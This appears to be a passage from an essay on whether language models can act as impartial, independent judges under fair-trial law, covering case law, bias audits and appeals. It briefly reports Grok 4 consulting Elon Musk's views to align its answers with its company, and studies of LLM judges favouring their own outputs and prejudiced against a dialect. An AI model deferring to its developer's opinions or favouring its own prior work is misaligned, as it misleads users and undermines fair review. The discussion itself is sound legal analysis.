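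Disclosure would help, but few courts require it. Judges in England and Wales do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and under New Zealand's guidance judges need not disclose their use of a chatbot. CEPEJ believes that parties have a right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted, but its guidelines are not binding. Webber Wentzel could find no binding instrument that obliges a judge to disclose. South Africa might become the exception. Media reports describe an unpublished draft policy that would require judges to name the tool and its contribution whenever generative AI had materially contributed to a document. India's draft would require a declaration from those who file AI-assisted documents, according to the Supreme Court Observer.

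The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee notes that Quebec's guidelines do not require disclosure either. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, Lee (2026) thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail the test in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013). The trial judge in that case had copied large parts of the reasons almost word for word from one side's submissions. Canada's Supreme Court held that copying alone is not enough to overturn a judgment. The challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently.

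Lee is probably too optimistic about challengers' chances. The trial judge's copying was extensive and undisputed, yet the Supreme Court refused to set the judgment aside on that ground. A judgment would be even harder to challenge if the judge had used a model, changed some of its wording and cited only real cases.

Even a litigant who could prove every allegation might have no claim for damages. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case. Judges have absolute immunity for judicial acts, so he argued that a ruling made without human thought was not one. On 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute arose from a case before the defendant.

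As Eugene Volokh points out in Reason, the federal court did not decide whether the allegation was true, because the judge would have been immune either way. It also didn't decide whether such a ruling would be lawful. Immunity protects judges even when they act maliciously, which they are not permitted to do. But the reasoning does show that a judge's thinking matters little in law. An order counts as a judicial act because of the kind of act it is and the case it belongs to, regardless of who or what wrote it.

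An appeal and a disciplinary complaint remain possible. An appeal court will mostly look for errors in the reasons, so it might uphold a well-drafted order that no human had considered. A disciplinary body looks at the conduct itself, but it still needs evidence of it. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, India's Supreme Court called a trial court's reliance on AI-invented precedents "misconduct" and not a mere error in decision-making, according to Chambers and Partners.

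Courts could create that evidence by supplying the tool themselves. The researchers in Pakistan could say what share of prompts delegated substantial work only because JudgeGPT ran on their own platform and kept logs. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) reports that several judges were already using AI privately by 2024, without any institutional oversight. The court has since run a supervised pilot, but according to the 2026 guidelines, no approved tool is available yet. A court could keep sealed logs, along with the judge's provisional view recorded before the model's output appeared. An appeal court or disciplinary body could then open them if there was a serious reason for doubt. Judges would reasonably object to routine inspection, because it could discourage them from testing arguments they might later reject.

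## Whether a model can be independent and impartial

Logs can show how much of a decision came from a model, but not whether the model favoured one side. Fair trial law addresses that problem by requiring a tribunal to be impartial and independent. An impartial tribunal favours neither party, and an independent one takes no orders from the government, the parties or anyone else outside the court. A decision-maker can meet one requirement without the other. For example, a judge whom no minister can remove may still despise the defendant, while an official whom a minister can dismiss at will may have no feelings about the defendant. A model is more likely to be in the official's position, with no feelings about the defendant but under the control of someone outside the court.

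### The two tests of impartiality

The European Court of Human Rights distinguished subjective from objective impartiality in *Piersack v. Belgium* (1982). A Belgian court had convicted Piersack of murder, and its presiding judge had previously run the section of the prosecutor's office that dealt with the case. The European Court saw no reason to doubt the judge personally. It still found a violation, without establishing how much he had worked on the case, because his former position was enough to raise a legitimate doubt about his impartiality. But it thought barring former prosecutors from every case their old office had handled would go too far.

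The subjective test concerns what a particular judge believed and did. The Court presumes under this test that judges are free of personal prejudice, as it repeated in *Morice v. France*. Few litigants can prove what a judge was thinking, so most complaints depend on the objective test.

In *Micallef v. Malta* (2009), a dispute between neighbours, the presiding judge on appeal was the brother of one of the winning side's lawyers and the uncle of another. The European Court held that these ties justified the losing neighbour's fear of bias, whatever the judge actually thought. The Court also considers whether national law has adequate rules on when judges must withdraw, and Malta's rules at the time were inadequate.

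In *Kyprianou v. Cyprus* (2005), the judges failed both tests, which is unusual. A defence lawyer quarrelled with the three judges trying his client for murder and accused them of passing notes during his cross-examination. The same judges convicted him of contempt of court and sentenced him to five days in prison. They failed the objective test because they had acted as complainants, witnesses, prosecutors and judges in one dispute, and the subjective test because they said they felt deeply insulted "as persons".

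### Prejudice without a motive

A model has real advantages over a human judge. It has no relatives practising law, no shares and no career, and it would presumably not have jailed Kyprianou out of wounded pride. However, the subjective test covers prejudice as well as self-interest. A judge who believes that people from one part of town usually lie is biased even if they gain nothing from the belief.

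Models can acquire prejudices of this kind. Stolper's *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces them to past judgments in the training data and to the experts who label examples or grade a model's answers. In an experiment by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024, language models judged hypothetical defendants from short texts in either African American English or standard American English. The texts mentioned neither the crime nor the speaker's race. The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In a separate test on murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

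Those models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that models could describe African Americans favourably when asked about them directly and still associate the dialect with bad character. An auditor who tested for prejudice only by swapping the names in a file might have missed it.

The subjective test concerns the particular case, and a difference of five to seven percentage points would not prove that prejudice decided any one case. Stolper thinks bias in an AI system is even harder for a party to prove than bias in a judge, and would therefore rely more on the objective test. Bias in an AI system is harder to prove unless the court lets the defence rerun the case with the dialect changed.

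The objective test might also cover group bias. If a published audit found that a model convicted speakers of one dialect more often on the same evidence, every defendant who spoke it would have a legitimate reason to fear that the model was biased. A judge's signature on the verdict would not by itself remove that fear. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a risk score partly because the judge was free to disregard it. Stolper objects that a judge's final say does not guarantee impartiality, since biased advice can still influence the result.

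### When the developer has an interest in the case

In 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for training models on its articles. It would be wrong for one of OpenAI's models to decide that case, even though the model would gain nothing from the outcome.

English law reached a similar conclusion about human judges long ago. In *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company, although nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. In December 1998 the Lords annulled their own decision on the extradition of Augusto Pinochet because Lord Hoffmann, who had no money at stake, was a director of a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had joined the case. The rule that nobody may judge their own cause therefore covers ties to a party as well as personal gain, and few ties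 are closer than the one between a model and the company that trained it.

A developer can influence a model's opinions without intending to. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering contested questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had searched for what the company or Musk might have said, to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the model's instructions. A court could not rely on users to notice similar behavior in a confidential case.

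Developers will more often have an indirect interest, for example because a party is a large customer or the ruling could make all AI companies liable for something. The European Court of Human Rights faced similar questions of degree in *Koulias v. Cyprus* (2020), where a judge's relative worked for a law firm involved in the case. According to The Shift News' *European Court of Human Rights judgment sheds light on Mercieca case* (2020), the relevant factors included the relative's role in the case and position in the firm, the firm's size and internal structure, and any financial benefit to the relative. If the same factors applied to developers, a model could probably decide a debt claim against one of its developer's thousands of business customers, but it could not decide whether AI companies must pay for training data.

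*Recusal*, meaning a judge's withdrawal from a case, is simple when a colleague can take over. An objection to a model's developer, however, applies to every copy of the model in every court. A replacement model would have to come from an unrelated company, which is hard to find when there are few leading developers and some of the largest technology companies have invested in their rivals. A court system that used models to decide cases would therefore need at least two unrelated suppliers, or enough human judges to take the cases its model could not hear.

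Courts may also be reluctant to acknowledge a widespread defect. A reconstituted judicial council recommended more than 3,000 of Poland's judges, about 30% of the judiciary, under a disputed procedure. In March 2026 the CJEU considered a request to remove one of them from a case. Polskie Radio reported that the CJEU left a Polish court to assess all the circumstances of the appointment and decide whether they could raise reasonable doubts in citizens' minds. Case-by-case assessment is sensible for 3,000 different people, but it would make less sense if a third of a country's courts used the same flawed model. Suspending that model, however, could bring those courts to a halt.

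### What the parties would need to know

Parties can only object to a conflict of interest they know about. Stolper argues that they should know when a court has used AI, what the AI did and how far it may have influenced the result. UNESCO's draft guidelines for courts, which Stolper discusses, suggest that when a judgment uses AI-generated text, the court should attach the prompts and the AI's answers. To assess impartiality, the parties would also need the developer's name, the model version and any standing instructions from the court or ministry.

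The timing of disclosure also matters. A Dutch court acknowledged in a 2024 judgment that it had used ChatGPT to estimate how long solar panels last. The court was commendably open, but a party who first learns of an estimate from the judgment can dispute it only on appeal.

Stolper compares an AI opinion to the submissions of France's Government Commissioner, an independent lawyer who advised the administrative courts on how to decide each case. In *Kress v. France* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the Commissioner attended the judges' private deliberations after making those submissions. A party whom the Commissioner had publicly opposed could reasonably fear that this gave the Commissioner a further chance to influence the judges in secret. Stolper instead attributes the violation to the parties' inability to comment on the submissions, but the Court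 rejected that complaint because lawyers could ask about their general tenor beforehand and reply in writing afterwards.

*Kress* is still useful for AI because it also concerns fairness between the parties. A court could meet much of that concern by sending the parties a model's opinion and inviting replies. A judge who went on consulting the same model while deliberating would recreate the situation the Court condemned, unless a judge's exchanges with software count as private research. No court appears to have decided whether they do.

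### Independence and the power to change a model

In *Findlay v. United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights assessed independence by how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the tribunal appears independent. The case concerned a British court-martial. The officer who convened it had chosen the charges and appointed its members, who were all his subordinates, and its decision took effect only when he confirmed it. The Court found that the court-martial was neither independent nor impartial.

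A justice ministry would have similar power over a model if it commissioned the model, wrote its instructions and could withdraw it. The state is also a party to every prosecution. Buying a commercial model would not remove the state's influence entirely, because governments regulate what commercial models may say. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In 2025 a US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met the government's standard of ideological neutrality.

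Security of tenure protects human judges mainly by removing the fear of losing their jobs. A minister who wants different judgments from a human court has to threaten or bribe people, who may refuse, resign or tell the press. With a model, the minister needs only to have somebody retrain it or add a sentence to its instructions. Job security can't protect a model from this, so its independence would depend entirely on restrictions on the people who can alter it. Górski thought technical safeguards could provide this, and some are straightforward. A court could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved model, which would no longer match if anybody changed the file. It would have to do the same for the model's instructions and the databases it searches.

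EU law already restricts the removal of a human judge from a case. In October 2021 the governing college of a regional court in Słupsk, Poland, took about 70 pending cases away from one of its judges. The CJEU ruled in 2025 that such a decision needs objective and precise criteria and a statement of reasons. Its press release, *Niezawisłość sędziowska* ("Judicial independence", 2025), explains that without these safeguards the decision could be arbitrary or even a disguised punishment. Replacing one version of a model with another partway through a case should meet at least the same standard, because the replacement could change who wins.

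However, permanent tenure would be a mistake. If testing showed that a model was biased against one ethnic group, nobody would want to wait until the end of a ten-year term to correct it. A judicial council could approve corrections under published criteria and apply them to new cases. The old version could finish pending cases unless the council found it too unreliable and suspended it. Litigants who had lost cases decided by the biased version would need a way to reopen them.

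### Poland's judge-picking software

The CJEU has now considered independence in relation to much simpler software. Polish courts use a system called SLPS to assign cases to judges at random, so that nobody can steer a case to a friendly judge. But the Minister of Justice developed the system and sets its rules, and its source code is secret.

In *Rowicz* (C-159/25), the college of the Warsaw Regional Court released a judge from cases she already had, and SLPS drew a replacement. The Warsaw court asked the CJEU whether the resulting bench was an independent and impartial tribunal. In its questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025), the court described the release as arbitrary and pointed out that nobody could check the system for errors or manipulation. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*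 adds the objection that if somebody improperly removes a judge and a machine then draws a new one, the result looks like chance, although a person intervened one step earlier.

In March 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the CJEU on the case, objected mainly to that earlier human step. In his opinion, EU law forbids national rules that let a court body take cases from a judge without stated criteria or reasons, even if the judge consents. He accepted a random draw if safeguards prevented arbitrary use and undue interference.

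The CJEU accepted the bench in its judgment of 15 October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* ("The random case allocation system is not ideal", 2026), it held that judges whom the system selects after a colleague has asked to be released form an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even if the judge concerned cannot challenge the reassignment. The CJEU also indicated that the system should operate under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

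The judgment suggests that software does not make a court dependent on the government merely because a ministry built it. It offers much less support for letting a ministry's model decide cases. A fair lottery has a simple definition, so anyone with enough records can check whether each judge receives the expected share of cases, but there is no such definition of a fair set of judgments. Publishing the rules may also be enough for a lottery, because they largely determine what it should do, whereas publishing a language model's rules would reveal little about how it decides.

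SLPS also shows how easily a government can change such a system. 300polityka (2025) reported that in October 2025 Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek announced that SLPS would no longer draw all three members of a panel. It would draw only the reporting judge, and the court's president, after consulting the college, would set the rules for selecting the other two. Żurek said that random panels had delayed cases and left judges running between hearings. That may well be a good reason, but the same power over a model that decided cases would let a minister change the outcomes.

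### The same model in several roles

A judge who has made decisions in a case before trial may still try it, within limits. In *Hauschildt v. Denmark* (1989), a judge had repeatedly kept a man in custody before presiding over his trial for fraud and embezzlement. The European Court of Human Rights held that such earlier rulings do not normally make a judge partial, because having grounds to suspect someone is different from finding them guilty. But nine of the custody orders relied on a provision that required a "particularly confirmed suspicion", so the judge had already considered something very close to the question of guilt, and the Court found a violation. The Court was stricter about review in *De Haan v. the Netherlands* (1997), where a judge presided over the court that heard an objection to his own decision.

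By analogy, a model that had only flagged a tax return as unusual could perhaps decide a later dispute about it, but a model that had concluded that the taxpayer committed fraud should not decide the taxpayer's guilt. No model should decide an appeal against its own judgment.

Starting a new session of the same model is not equivalent to assigning a new judge, because the model is likely to repeat the same mistake when given the same file. This would also weaken an appeal. If the file contains the earlier decision, the model's output might favour that decision because the same model generated it. A new session may still have some advantage over returning the case to the same judge. It starts without any memory of the earlier conclusion, and the model has no reputation to protect, so it might depart from that conclusion more readily than a judge would.

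Researchers have tested whether models favour their own writing, because developers often use one model to grade another. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared how models and people chose between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and the first version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to confirm a bias.

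Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles written by themselves, by other models and by people. The models tended to score their own summaries higher even when human readers judged the quality equal. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. They then trained the two weaker models on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. As a model got better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them grew stronger.

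In later experiments, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was particularly inclined to prefer its own mistake, though reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency. The tendency is worrying for appeals because an appeal matters most when the first decision was wrong.

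Koki Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggest that models may prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If so, the bias could affect the parties as well as appeals. A litigant whose lawyer drafted the pleadings with the court's own model might have an advantage over one whose pleadings were written without a model. The effect may also extend to related models. Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges favoured systems trained on their own output and, to a lesser degree, systems trained on the output of other models in the same family.

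None of these experiments involved a model reviewing its own legal judgment, and most of the models are now obsolete. A developer might be able to show that its current model has no such preference. But the ruling in *De Haan*, under the rule against judging one's own cause, did not depend on how strongly the judge favoured his first decision. The objective test is whether doubt about the model's impartiality is legitimate, and these results are enough to make it legitimate until somebody tests the particular model on the particular task.

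It is harder to decide whether two different models from the same developer are independent of each other. Judges often review the work of people who attended the same law school, and *Piersack* warns against disqualifying people for every institutional link. But two successive models can share training data, graders and instructions, which is much more than two judges share. A court that wanted real separation between investigation, decision and review would use models from different developers, and still test whether those models tended to make the same mistakes.

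### Biased judges and testable models

The outcome of a case can depend heavily on which human judge hears it, which strengthens the argument for models. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. At least one of them must have been badly wrong, yet an applicant who complained of bias would probably have failed the subjective test. Governments don't always welcome such research. Stolper describes a French project that used machine learning to identify judges who rejected most of their asylum cases. France responded by making it a crime to analyse or predict the behaviour of individual judges.

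A model can be tested much more thoroughly than a judge. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) wrote 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 versions. Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 somewhat favoured women and non-white people and disadvantaged older people. Simple instructions, such as telling the model that discrimination was illegal, greatly reduced these differences. Nobody could put that many versions to a judge, and judges already know that discrimination is illegal.

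Peluso Lopes (2025) rejects the idea that human and artificial bias are equally problematic in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*. One reason is that a single system can spread an error much further than a single judge could, although one correction can also reach every court. The greater difficulty is that errors can arise from associations nobody knows about. Tamkin and colleagues varied characteristics they had already thought of, so their test would not have revealed a prejudice against a dialect.

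A well-tested model might be more impartial than many judges, and it may also be less susceptible to sympathy. A court would need to let independent researchers and the parties choose some of the tests, because a developer has little incentive to look for embarrassing results. Testing does less to ensure independence, because a result applies only to one version of a model under one set of instructions. A government that could quietly change the model or its instructions would still control the court.

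## What an effective appeal requires

Testing a model before it decides cases will not catch every mistake, so many proposals for automated decisions also rely on appeals. The model decides quickly and cheaply, and anyone who objects can take the case to a person. Fair trial law permits this for some decisions and probably forbids it for others, depending on what kind of body decides first and how much the human reviewer can re-examine. Even where it is lawful, it corrects few mistakes if few people appeal.

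### Appeals, remedies and court review

A right of appeal in the strict sense exists mainly in criminal law. Article 14 § 5 of the Covenant gives it to everyone convicted of a crime, and the UN Human Rights Committee requires the higher tribunal to look at the evidence as well as the law, although it need not hold a new trial. The European equivalent is Article 2 of Protocol No. 7, a 1984 addition to the European Convention that binds only the states that have ratified it. The United Kingdom never signed it. The protocol lets states refuse an appeal when the offence is minor, when the highest court held the original trial, or when an appeal court convicted the defendant after an acquittal. The Committee rejects the last two exceptions unless a state entered a reservation when it joined the Covenant.

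The right to an effective remedy is broader but weaker. Under Article 13 of the European Convention, anyone with an arguable complaint that the state has violated their Convention rights must be able to take it to a national authority, which need not be a court. Article 47 of the EU Charter requires a tribunal, but only for rights under EU law. Neither article entitles someone to a second court hearing if they have already had a proper one.

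Article 6 itself requires court review of administrative decisions. An official who refuses a benefit is not a tribunal, so the person refused must be able to challenge the decision before one.

These rules do not cover people who lose an ordinary civil case in court. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024) confirms that the Convention gives no right, as such, to an appeal in civil matters, and Article 14 § 5 does not apply to them either. If a model ever qualified as a tribunal for small claims, Article 6 would therefore not require an appeal from it to a human judge. This makes whether a model can be a tribunal even more important in civil cases than in criminal ones, where most defendants would at least have a right to some review.

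### When a body that is not a court may decide first

In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a professional association had disciplined two doctors. The European Court of Human Rights held that either the association's disciplinary bodies had to comply with Article 6, or a court with full jurisdiction had to be able to review their decisions.

The European Court of Human Rights extended this to minor offences in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), where a local authority had fined a Turkish driver 60 marks for hitting a parked car. The Court accepted that a state might have good reason to relieve its courts of traffic offences because there are so many, as long as the driver could take any decision to a tribunal that met the requirements of Article 6. It later applied the same condition to a much heavier penalty in *A. Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), where the Italian competition authority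 had fined a company €6 million. The Court found no violation because the administrative courts had thoroughly reviewed the fine.

The Court tolerates a first decision by an official who lacks independence because a tribunal can later decide the matter properly. A tribunal could do the same after a decision by a model, so a state could probably let a model make the first decision on welfare benefits, licences and traffic fines if a human court could then rehear the case. This is an inference, since the Court has only considered human officials.

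Data protection law offers a similar protection. *Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, describes the right to human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR as a safeguard that applies after a decision has been made. But an employee of the organisation that made the decision can provide that intervention, whereas Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a court.

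### What the court must be able to re-examine

The European Court of Human Rights often accepts that a court has full jurisdiction even if it cannot decide everything again. To judge this, the European Court considers the subject of the decision, the procedure that produced it, and what the parties dispute.

In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector found that Bryan, a farmer, had put up two buildings that looked like houses rather than barns. The inspector was not fully independent, because a minister could take a case away from him, and the High Court could not retry the facts. The European Court of Human Rights still found no violation of the right to a fair trial, because the inspector had followed a procedure much like a court's and Bryan's challenge in the High Court concerned planning policy rather than what the buildings looked like.

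*Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006) shows the limit of this tolerance. Tsfayo, an asylum seeker, had claimed housing benefit late and said she had not known anything was wrong until her landlord tried to repossess her flat. A review board did not believe her. Five of its members were councillors from the council that would have to pay part of the benefit. The High Court could quash a finding that no evidence supported, but it could not hear her and judge her honesty for itself. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because whether she had a good excuse was a simple question of fact that needed no expertise, and no independent tribunal had the power to decide it.

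In an earlier English case about the same kind of board, Mr Justice Moses explained that the problem remains even when a decision is clear and well supported. A board's tie to one party can affect how it weighs the evidence without showing in its reasons, and a court that cannot weigh the evidence itself cannot correct these "often imperceptible effects". His point applies at least as strongly to models. If a model gives slightly less weight to evidence from people who write in a certain dialect, its findings may still read well, and a judge who is allowed to check them only for obvious errors will uphold them.

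The line between *Bryan* and *Tsfayo* is not always easy to draw. The UK Supreme Court's *Tomlinson and others (FC) v Birmingham City Council* (2010) concerned homeless applicants whose appeals went to a county court that could not make fresh findings of fact and had to accept the council's conclusions on credibility. One of them, Fazia Ali, said she had never received a letter warning her what would happen if she refused the home she was offered. A council officer disbelieved her. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the officer was not an independent tribunal, but found the limited review sufficient because of the safeguards in the officer's procedure and the nature of the scheme, which was meant to distribute scarce housing without excessive cost. It is fair to question why Ali's honesty deserved less scrutiny than Tsfayo's.

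The fullest statement of the law is in *Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018). A judicial council had disciplined a Portuguese judge, partly for allegedly calling an inspector a liar on the telephone, which she denied. The council suspended her for 240 days without letting her speak at its sittings or hearing the witnesses. On appeal, the Supreme Court said it could correct only gross and obvious errors of fact, and refused her a public hearing. The European Court of Human Rights thought the Supreme Court had answered each of her arguments adequately, but still found a violation. The penalty was serious and the case depended on who was telling the truth, so the Supreme Court should have examined the facts more thoroughly and heard her in person.

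If these cases applied to models and a model found that somebody had lied about a late claim, a court would have to be able to hear that person again. A model that decided which of fifty projects best met a ministry's grant criteria might need only lighter review, particularly if the applicants had seen and answered its assessment before the decision became final.

But British judges leave planning policy to ministers and inspectors partly because ministers answer to parliament and can lose their jobs over a bad policy. A model is neither elected nor accountable in this way. A court would have good reason to defer to a minister's policy that a model had applied, but much less reason to defer to the model's own policy judgment.

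A reviewing court must also be able to quash a decision and then either decide the matter itself or send it back. The case may go back to the same body, which makes some sense when the officials there can read the court's ruling and reconsider. If the decision came from a model that is likely to repeat it, the court would need to add binding instructions, send the case to someone else, or decide the case itself.

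Criminal appeals can require a hearing too. In its first judgment about Moreira Ferreira, in 2011, the European Court of Human Rights held that a Portuguese appeal court had to hear her directly before deciding whether she had diminished criminal responsibility. A system in which a model convicted people and judges reviewed only the papers would breach this requirement whenever an appeal raised a question of that kind.

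### Why ordinary courts must be fair from the start

A government might propose that a model try burglary cases, with a full appeal to human judges for everyone it convicts. Belgium made a comparable argument in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984). Albert De Cubber had stood trial for forgery and related offences before three judges in Oudenaarde, one of whom had earlier led the investigation against him. They sentenced him to five years in prison on the main charges, and the Ghent Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to three. Belgium argued that only the appeal judges, whose impartiality nobody doubted, had to satisfy Article 6.

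The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. States create several levels of court to give people more protection, so the existence of an appeal cannot justify less protection at the first level. The rulings on doctors and traffic fines concerned bodies outside the ordinary court system. They did not reduce what Article 6 requires in its "traditional and natural sphere of application", which includes criminal trials. To cure the defect, the Ghent court would have had to quash the whole judgment on the ground that the trial court was wrongly composed, and it had not done so.

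Belgium also pleaded a shortage of judges. The workload of its smaller courts had more than doubled since 1970, with no increase in staff. The Court replied that states must organise their legal systems so that they comply with Article 6.

*De Cubber* doesn't settle whether a model can be a tribunal, but it means governments can't avoid that question by pointing to a later appeal. A model may try cases at first instance if it can be an independent and impartial tribunal. Otherwise, a human appeal court would have to annul its judgment entirely and start again, which would defeat the purpose of using the model.

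In a British homelessness case from 2003, Lord Hoffmann said the rule of law requires judges, rather than officials, to decide whether someone has committed a crime and to settle disputes over private rights. This principle "does not yield to utilitarian arguments" about cost. He accepted that parliament may consider cost when it sets up a welfare or regulatory scheme. On this view, a model could make the first decision on a housing benefit claim, but not on whether a tenant owes a private landlord rent.

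Governments have some power to move the boundary. Germany had taken careless driving out of its criminal code's ordinary procedure before *Öztürk*, and the Court accepted the new system even though it still regarded the offence as criminal under Article 6. A state might similarly try to give small debt claims to an agency that used a model. This would probably go too far under Hoffmann's principle, because a debt is a private right. Germany's automated payment orders avoid this problem because the machine never resolves a dispute. If the debtor objects in time, the claim goes to ordinary court proceedings.

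### Remedies against opaque systems

The right to go to court does little to help a person if neither they nor the judge can find out why a system reached its result. The CJEU considered this problem in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a Belgian organisation's challenge to rules on airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, police units compare passengers' details with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

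*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. The court added that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which would deprive that person of the judicial remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees.

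The ban on self-learning systems depends on one word in one directive, and it would not clearly cover a language model that stays the same until its developer updates it. The argument about remedies applies more broadly, because Article 47 applies wherever EU law gives someone a right, and a model can be opaque without learning anything new. The CJEU also required officials to check each match individually by non-automated means. At least five out of six people the systems flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches.

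How much a model's opacity matters depends on the kind of review. A court that rehears the whole case can reach its own conclusion without knowing how the model reached the first one, but a court that can correct only obvious errors has to know what the model relied on, and the model's stated reasons may not reveal this. Governments therefore can't easily combine an opaque model with limited review. Even when a full rehearing is available, people need enough information about the decision to judge whether it is worth challenging.

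### Complaints to online platforms

EU law applies a similar two-stage structure to private companies that Article 6 does not cover. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

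The platform may therefore remove the post automatically and must involve a person only if the user complains. This is a sensible compromise for companies that make millions of such decisions, but the wording requires less of the staff than it first appears to. "Supervision" could describe one employee who oversees a queue of several thousand complaints and opens a few of them. The word "solely" has the same weakness here as in Article 22 of the GDPR. A dissatisfied user can then go to an independent dispute settlement body or to court, although few people will sue over a deleted post.

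### How many errors an appeal corrects

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 4% of them, or 4,000, wrongly go against the person concerned. If 10% of those people appeal, the reviewer sees 400 of the wrong decisions. A reviewer who corrects 80% of those fixes 320 errors and leaves 3,680 in place.

Now suppose that the reviewer is a model that repeats 90% of the original errors, perhaps because it is the same model that made them or a closely related one. It fixes only 40 errors. These numbers are invented, but the share of errors that appeals correct is always the appeal rate multiplied by the correction rate. Here that share is 8% with the human reviewer and 1% with the model.

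| Who appeals and who reviews | Wrong decisions appealed | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% appeal to a person who corrects 80% | 400 | 320 | 3,680 |
| 10% appeal to a model that repeats 90% | 400 | 40 | 3,960 |
| 10% appeal to a perfect reviewer | 400 | 400 | 3,600 |
| 50% appeal to a person who corrects 80% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

Even a perfect reviewer would leave 3,600 errors uncorrected, because nobody would appeal those decisions. Getting more people to appeal or improving the first decision helps much more than finding a better reviewer. If the agency cut its error rate from 4% to 3%, it would spare 1,000 people a wrong decision, about three times as many as the human reviewer helps. A government that replaced officials with a more accurate model could therefore reduce total errors even if it weakened the appeal, but that would not help the people whose cases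 the model got wrong.

The calculation leaves out mistakes in people's favour, which they have no reason to appeal. It also leaves out unfounded appeals, which affect how well the system appears to work. Suppose that 2% of the 96,000 people with correct decisions also appeal, and that neither reviewer overturns any of those decisions. The human reviewer would then overturn about 14% of the 2,320 appeals, and the model under 2%. An agency could present the model's low rate as proof that its first decisions were excellent, when the rate was low because the model made the same mistakes.

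In the Ramos case, the Portuguese government cited a similar statistic as evidence that its system worked properly. It reported that over about six years the Supreme Court had upheld 53 of the judicial council's disciplinary decisions and overturned eight. A 13% success rate for appeals is consistent with a system that works properly, but also with a court that refuses to re-examine the facts.

### Why people do not appeal

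An appeal often costs more than the decision is worth. Öztürk's fine was 60 marks, but the German court charged him 63.90 marks for the interpreter at his hearing. The European Court of Human Rights found that this charge violated Article 6, which guarantees a free interpreter to a defendant who needs one. Tsfayo's dispute concerned about £1,000 in unpaid benefits, and her claim for legal costs came to about £25,000. She won eight years after the period her benefits claim covered. Few people would pursue a claim of that size for so long, and few lawyers would take the case unless it had public funding or raised a point of principle.

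Deadlines stop other people from appealing. Homeless applicants in England have 21 days to appeal to the county court, and may spend that time looking for somewhere to sleep. People also have to realise that the decision is wrong, which is difficult if the letter says only that they don't qualify.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid 370 rand (about $23) a month, shows how automation can make these problems worse. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and automated checks of bank accounts and government databases often decided the outcome. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that the system could count any deposit as income, including a loan or someone else's money, and that some of the databases were out of date. Applicants also had to appeal online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million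 at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. We can't tell from that fall how many refusals were wrong, but applicants without a reliable internet connection had little chance of finding out whether theirs was.

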